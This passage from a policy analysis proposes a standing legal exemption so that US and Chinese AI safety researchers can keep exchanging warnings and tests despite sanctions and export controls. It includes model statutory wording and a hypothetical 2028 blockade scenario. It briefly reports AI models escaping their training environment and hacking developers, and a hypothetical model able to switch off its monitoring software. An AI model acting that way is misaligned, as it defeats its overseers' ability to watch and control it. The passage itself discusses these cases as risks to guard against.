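| EU emergencies | Standing | Exporters with civilian recipients | EU trade sanctions on Russia | Still in the text in February 2024 |
| EU cyber-security | Standing at first | Exporters serving non-state civilian users | EU trade sanctions on Russia | Case by case by February 2024 |
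| EU aviation standards | Standing | People exchanging information for ICAO standards | EU aviation sanctions on Russia | Added five months after the invasion |
| US aircraft safety | Case by case | Applicants to OFAC | OFAC's Iran sanctions | Suspended in September 2026 |

Governments mostly kept or added permissions when stopping the work would have hurt them. Without the standards rule, American companies would lose influence over the products they sell, and without Russian parts or advice, some European reactors might be harder to run safely. Governments cut cyber-security help for Russian companies and safety licenses for Iranian aircraft, both of which mainly benefited people in the sanctioned countries.

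The EU's emergency exemption does not fit this pattern well, since it would usually help people in Russia. Governments may have kept it for humanitarian reasons, or because some disasters cross borders. With only six cases, other explanations are possible. For example, officials may find case-by-case permissions easy to keep because they can refuse each application.

### Does AI safety work have the same protection?

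Shared standards for testing AI models have the best claim to an exemption. If American laboratories stayed away from meetings that Chinese laboratories attended, they would lose influence over tests that foreign customers might later require. The Commerce Department has already accepted this argument for other technologies. But the argument rests on competition with China as much as on safety, so Commerce might reverse its position if officials decided that China was gaining more from the meetings.

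Warnings about dangerous faults would help the country that receives them, but the sender risks revealing something useful. In a crisis, each government might copy the EU's aviation rules and let its laboratories receive reports but forbid them to send technical details. If both did, neither would get the details it needed to repair its models.

Joint tests of unreleased models have the weakest claim to an exemption, because each country can test its own models without the other. AI laboratories also share nothing like the International Space Station, where one partner's withdrawal could endanger the other's crew. If American and Chinese testers stopped working together, their models would keep running, and the harm might appear months later, when one side released a model with a fault the other had already found. A minister under pressure to punish a rival could easily discount harm that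 is so delayed and hard to prove.

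## Drafting a standing exemption for AI safety exchanges and testing it in a crisis

An exemption for AI safety exchanges could borrow much of its structure from Resolution 2664, but it could not rely on the Security Council in the same way. The Council has not frozen the assets of any leading American or Chinese AI institution, and either government could veto an attempt to do so. Exempting AI safety work from UN asset freezes would therefore do almost nothing for joint work between a laboratory in California and an institute in Beijing.

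A UN exemption might help with a few other countries, such as North Korea or Iran, where a research body could come under a UN asset freeze. But the Security Council separately restricts scientific cooperation with North Korea, and an exemption from the asset freeze would not lift that restriction.

The United States, Britain and the EU wrote the humanitarian exemption into their own rules after a UN Security Council decision that bound them. No such decision would bind governments to protect AI safety exchanges, so each would have to act by choice, and would probably do so only if its rival did the same. Both sides would therefore have to put the protection in national law, with each country permitting what its own people send. China's commerce ministry could begin by excluding safety exchanges from the final version of the export controls it drafted in October 2026.

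### Model wording, part by part

The illustrative wording below is meant for a US statute with a Chinese counterpart. A real bill would need definitions and cross-references.

The first part sets out the permitted conduct:

A standing exemption could read: "A person may provide, receive or pay for information, software and services necessary and ordinarily incident to warning of a dangerous fault in an AI system, testing whether an AI system is dangerous, publishing research on AI risks, or meeting for these purposes. This permission does not cover copies of unpublished model weights, computing hardware, instructions for making a weapon, or material whose main use is to make AI systems more capable."

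The words "necessary and ordinarily incident" come from OFAC's *Authorized transactions necessary and ordinarily incident to publishing*, a general license in the Iran sanctions. They cover side costs such as a translator's fee. The draft describes purposes instead of formats because formats change. OFAC began licensing publishing work with some embargoed countries in December 2004, but later had to amend the licenses to cover software built into electronic publications (OFAC, 2007).

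The capability exclusion is the hardest part to apply. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made models both safer and more capable, so lawyers could disagree in good faith about whether its main use is safety or capability.

The second part says who may use the exemption:

> *Illustrative wording:* This permission applies to exchanges between institutions that a participating government has certified for AI safety work, and to anyone who funds, hosts, supplies or moves money for those exchanges. A certificate stays valid if a government later puts its holder on a sanctions or export control list, unless that government suspends the certificate under this Act.

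The second sentence is needed because the sanctioned party in an AI safety exchange may be the research partner itself, whereas in humanitarian work it is usually someone the charity has to pay in order to help civilians. An exemption that ended when a government listed the research partner would fail when the partners needed it.

Certification should happen before a crisis. Commerce exempted "certain trusted partners" from its restrictions on Mythos 5 in June 2026, but not until two weeks after imposing them, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One candidate for a certificate is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) treats as China's version of an AI safety institute.

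Each government could certify its own institutions and give the other 60 days to object, because if both had to approve every name, either could keep the list empty. To keep government agencies out, drafters could copy OFAC's publishing license for Iran. That license does not apply if the Iranian government is a party, but for this purpose OFAC does not count academic and research institutions as part of the government. A similar rule for China would still let Americans work with state-run research institutes.

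The third part lists the laws that the exemption overrides:

> *Illustrative wording:* This permission applies despite any prohibition under the sanctions, export control and research funding laws named in the annex, or under any law that replaces them. It also applies despite any order, letter or regulation made under those laws, before or after this Act takes effect.

A narrower clause would leave gaps. For example, OFAC licenses some publishing work with Cuba but leaves the Commerce Department's restrictions on particular recipients in force. Congress has also limited the two agencies differently. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that IEEPA, the main sanctions statute, forbids controls on informational materials, while the export control statute has no such limit. Commerce excludes published software from its rules, but only by regulation.

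The words about timing and replacement laws address two problems in IEEPA. When Congress exempted travel in 1994, it left existing restrictions on embargoed countries in place. The exemption for information still refers to two export control sections that Congress repealed in 2018, according to the U.S. Code.

The draft leaves out visas because governments are unlikely to give up control over who enters. If a consulate refused a visa, the partners could still meet by video.

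The fourth part deals with duration and withdrawal:

> The exemption could include this wording: "This permission has no end date. The government must review it every two years, but it stays in force if the review is late or inconclusive. The government may suspend a certificate only because of the holder's own conduct, and must publish its decision 60 days before the suspension begins. It may stop an exchange at once if it has evidence that the exchange is transferring excluded material."

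The requirement to cite the holder's own conduct would prevent suspensions like the Iran ones of August 2026, which OFAC did not base on anything the students had done. The notice period would give partners time to finish work. When Commerce put the Beijing institute BAAI on the Entity List in March 2025, it allowed a grace period of about 30 days for goods already in transit, but none for unfinished research.

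The two governments also need a rule for what happens if one of them withdraws its permission. Ending the whole arrangement automatically would repeat the weakness of the Iran deal's snapback procedure. The other government could instead keep its permission in force for another six months while the two try to repair the arrangement.

The fifth part covers safeguards and reporting:

> *(Illustrative wording)* Certificate holders must keep a record of what they send and report each technical exchange to their own government within 30 days. Independent inspectors may examine the records. A person who reasonably believes that this permission covers an exchange does not break the law by taking part in it.

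The last sentence follows the British humanitarian regulations. IEEPA already protects people who act in good faith under its rules and licenses, but that protection does not cover breaches of export control law. A laboratory unsure about its plans could also ask for a ruling and treat silence after five working days as approval, as some EU regimes allow for aid.

### Six legal forms, from weakest to strongest

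The same words would protect an exchange better in some legal forms than in others. This ranking is for the United States:

| Legal form | Who can end it | How fast | Cost of ending it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | The agency | At once, even without withdrawing it | Confusion and some lost trust |
| Posted license | The agency | The same day | Complaints from users |
| Regulation | The agency | The same day, if it may skip public comment | A published rule |
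| Executive agreement | The president or the other government | After any notice period, or on expiry | A diplomatic dispute |
| Treaty | In practice, the president or the other government | Often six months or more | A more serious diplomatic dispute |
| Statute | Congress, usually with the president's signature | Usually months, if at all | A public vote and time for opponents to organize |

Guidance comes last because an agency can ignore it. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security advised that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown found that companies widely relied on those opinions, which were still on the bureau's website in June 2026, when Commerce required a license for remote access to Anthropic's models.

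Guidance can still reduce over-compliance. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks, asked the bureau in *FLI Response to BIS* (Chaudhry and Klein, 2024) to state that friendly cooperation between Americans and Chinese is welcome under its chip rules. Such a statement might have reassured a university lawyer, but it would not have stopped a later order.

An exemption in a regulation is only slightly safer than one in a posted license, since OFAC suspended both kinds of permission for Iran in a single rule. The Commerce Department can act just as quickly. In November 2026 it extended the suspension of its rule on companies owned by listed organizations to 10 January 2027 without first inviting comments, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). Chatham House's *The US government's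 latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the government's approach to powerful AI "volatile" and argues that it undercuts safety abroad.

An executive agreement is an international agreement that the president makes without the Senate's consent. It would make withdrawal diplomatically harder, but it could still lapse. The science and technology agreement that the United States and China first signed in 1979 expired in August 2024, and the narrower version they signed that December focuses on basic research. An executive agreement also can't repeal a statute, so agencies would have to carry it out through licenses and regulations, which they could later change.

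Within the United States, a statute gives stronger protection than a treaty. A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, but recent presidents have left treaties without asking the Senate again. For example, the United States gave notice in May 2020 that it would leave the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed observation flights, and had left by November. But only an international agreement can commit China, so the best combination would be a treaty or executive agreement with a matching statute in each country.

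The exemption for informational materials shows how durable a statute can be. Congress added it to IEEPA in 1988 and widened it in 1994, and an appeals court has applied it in *Kalantari v. Nitv Inc* (OpenJurist). But OFAC has kept the exemption narrow. Its Iran rules exclude both unfinished work and substantive changes to existing work, as Sanction Law's *OFAC Issues Guidance on Publishing Activities* explains. A vague statute would leave officials similar room to narrow an exemption for AI safety exchanges. If Congress also let the president waive the new exemption, as it did with the one for donations of food and medicine, it would be little safer than a regulation.

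A Chinese statute would probably restrain China's leaders less, since the Communist Party directs the legislature and the courts. The main protection in China would be its leaders' fear of losing access to American safety work.

The strongest form of exemption is also the hardest to obtain. MacCarthy describes a bipartisan consensus in Washington that the United States should tighten its controls on Chinese AI companies. The exemption could be added to the Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress in June 2026 that would let Commerce regulate remote access to controlled items. Legislators who want Commerce to have that power might accept a narrow safety exception.

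### A blockade and a blacklisted institute

Suppose that in March 2028 China's navy blockades Taiwan. Within a week, OFAC puts a fictional body, the Hangzhou Testing Institute, on the SDN List because a military college pays for some of its work. The Commerce Department also adds the institute to the Entity List. A nonprofit laboratory in Boston is in the middle of five exchanges with the institute.

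Commerce can list the institute more easily than it can remove it. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), a committee of several departments adds names by majority vote but removes them only by unanimous vote, so a single department could keep the institute on the list after the blockade ends. The Boston laboratory might also have no warning, since the listing of BAAI took effect three days before it appeared in the Federal Register.

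The table shows what US law would probably allow in three situations:

| Exchange | No exemption | OFAC license alone | Statute covering several laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notice | A bare warning | A bare warning and published detail | A warning with the technical detail needed for a repair |
| Joint paper | Reading finished work | Writing and publishing the paper | Writing and publishing the paper |
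| Shared test set | Only if it is already public | Only if it is public or part of standards work | Yes, except for weapons instructions |
| Paid workshop | Travel, but no payment to the institute | Payment, and talks on published work | Payment, and talks on unpublished safety methods |
| Model weights | Only weights that are already public | Only weights that are already public | Supervised tests, but no copies of private weights |

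The laboratory has found that a widely used model can switch off the software that monitors it. Even with no exemption, its director can probably call the institute to warn it, because IEEPA exempts personal communication. But the institute needs the unpublished prompts that trigger the fault. Sending them may require a Commerce license, which the department would presumptively deny, and an OFAC license would not change that. Under the statute, the laboratory could send the prompts that afternoon.

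The joint paper is half written, and the laboratory would have to stop editing it with the institute if OFAC applied the rule from its Iran program. NeurIPS would also reject the paper, since its corrected policy, Baptista reports, still bars submissions from organizations on the SDN List. An OFAC license alone would solve both problems, because Commerce's rules already exclude basic research intended for publication.

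The shared test set contains 2,000 unpublished questions for detecting deceptive models. Publishing the questions would make sharing them lawful, but developers could then train their models to pass, and the test would lose its value. With an OFAC license, the partners might instead rely on the standards rule, as long as they were developing the questions into a public standard and met the rule's other conditions. The statute would let them share the questions privately.

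The workshop is in Hangzhou and costs $6,000 per person. IEEPA exempts ordinary travel, so the Boston researchers may fly there, but without an exemption they may not pay the institute's fee. Congress set the maximum civil penalty for a breach at the greater of $250,000, since raised for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction. Even the original $250,000 is more than 40 times the fee. An OFAC license or the statute would make the payment lawful, though the laboratory's bank might still refuse to send it.

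Last, the institute wants to study an unreleased American model. Commerce removed its special control category for model weights on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That would not help the institute if Commerce restricted it as broadly as BAAI, which needs a license for every item under the export rules. The draft statute also excludes copies of unpublished weights, but it would let the institute send questions to the model while the developer keeps the weights on its own computers.

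A month into the blockade, the president wants to look tougher. If the laboratory has only an OFAC license, OFAC can suspend the license that day, and work on the joint paper stops. Under the statute, the president needs an act of Congress to end the whole exemption. Officials can still suspend the institute's certificate, and the military funding gives them an argument based on the institute's own conduct. The 60 days' notice might be long enough to finish the paper, but it is too short for a year of testing.

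Beijing can also end all five exchanges by ordering the institute to stop replying. No American statute could prevent that.

### Objections to an AI exemption

Nobody seems to have proposed this exemption, so no official or analyst appears to have argued publicly against it. But officials who favor tighter controls have given reasons that would also count against it.

Safety research can make a rival's models more capable, because a test that finds where a model fails also shows its developer what to improve. Even supervised access carries the risk of distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review notes that Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this. The exemption could cap the number of questions in each test and let inspectors check the logs. Some useful knowledge would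 still leak, so governments should accept the exemption only if they think shared warnings and tests are worth that loss.

Another objection is that certified institutions could shelter intelligence or military work. Commerce said it listed BAAI for developing large AI models and advanced chips for defense purposes and for trying to acquire American items to support China's military. BAAI replied that its research is public and that it takes part in international dialogues on AI safety (Cheng, 2025, *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*). Both accounts could be true, since one institute can do both military work and sincere safety work.

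Americans have also defended safety talks partly for the intelligence they provide. Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, wants the talks to continue because they show where China is going with AI. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes her asking whether the United States should cut itself off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". A Chinese security official could cite that remark as a reason to keep Chinese scientists at home.

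Espionage would remain illegal under the exemption, and the records would make some abuse easier to find. But inspectors can't check what a visiting scientist remembers, so the safest exchanges reveal little beyond their stated purpose, such as a warning about one fault. A long residency inside a laboratory is much harder to justify.

One objection is that humanitarian aid has a legal foundation that AI safety lacks. The laws of war require the parties to a conflict to allow impartial relief for civilians in need, subject to conditions, and no comparable rule requires a state to share AI safety research. Supporters should concede this and argue from national interest, as Commerce did when it exempted standards work. Recent accidents help their case because they show that laboratories in the United States and China are dealing with similar failures. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening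 for Global AI Safety* (2026) recounts how OpenAI models broke out of their training environment in July 2026 and hacked both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Investigators later found that models from Anthropic, Google and the Chinese developer Moonshot had also acted outside the limits of their tests. But national interest is a less secure basis for an exemption than a legal duty, which would still bind a government that decided its interests had changed.

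Critics could also say that an exemption permits contact but can't make anyone talk. China suspended climate talks and several military channels with the United States in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and no sanctions exemption would have kept them open. Political signals about AI are mixed. Trump has rejected calls to slow the development of the most advanced models, writing that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Yet *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that his government was holding talks on AI guardrails while he dismissed them in public.

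Permission can still affect researchers who want to talk but fear the consequences. A computer scientist at a leading American public university told The Wire China that "everyone tends to overreact" to stay safe. He is careful with Chinese colleagues even though his research is public. The Wire China also warned, in *Freezing China Out of Setting the Rules for AI* (2025), that blacklisting BAAI would make it harder for countries to cooperate on AI's risks. Contacts maintained in quieter periods may be easier to use in a crisis. In Hass (2026), *From Geneva*, R. David Edelman, who spent seven years in a private dialogue on AI and national security, discusses the value of continuing such talks despite the rivalry.

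The last objection is that a government loses leverage if it promises never to cut off safety exchanges, because it can't threaten to do so in a negotiation. The US has already used export controls as bargaining chips. Koren and Spicher report in *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* that Commerce paused its export control actions against China after Trump and Xi met in Busan in October 2025. Commerce also suspended the rule on companies owned by listed organizations, which would have restricted an estimated 20,000 companies in China.

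Safety exchanges are poor leverage by comparison, because a government that stops them also loses warnings about its own models. MacCarthy argues that even chip controls now mainly speed up China's drive for self-sufficiency. His argument is about hardware, so it does not prove that ending a safety exchange would gain nothing. A president might want to cancel a workshop to signal anger without immediately harming anyone. The draft would still let the president keep American officials at home, but not use sanctions or export controls to keep private researchers away.
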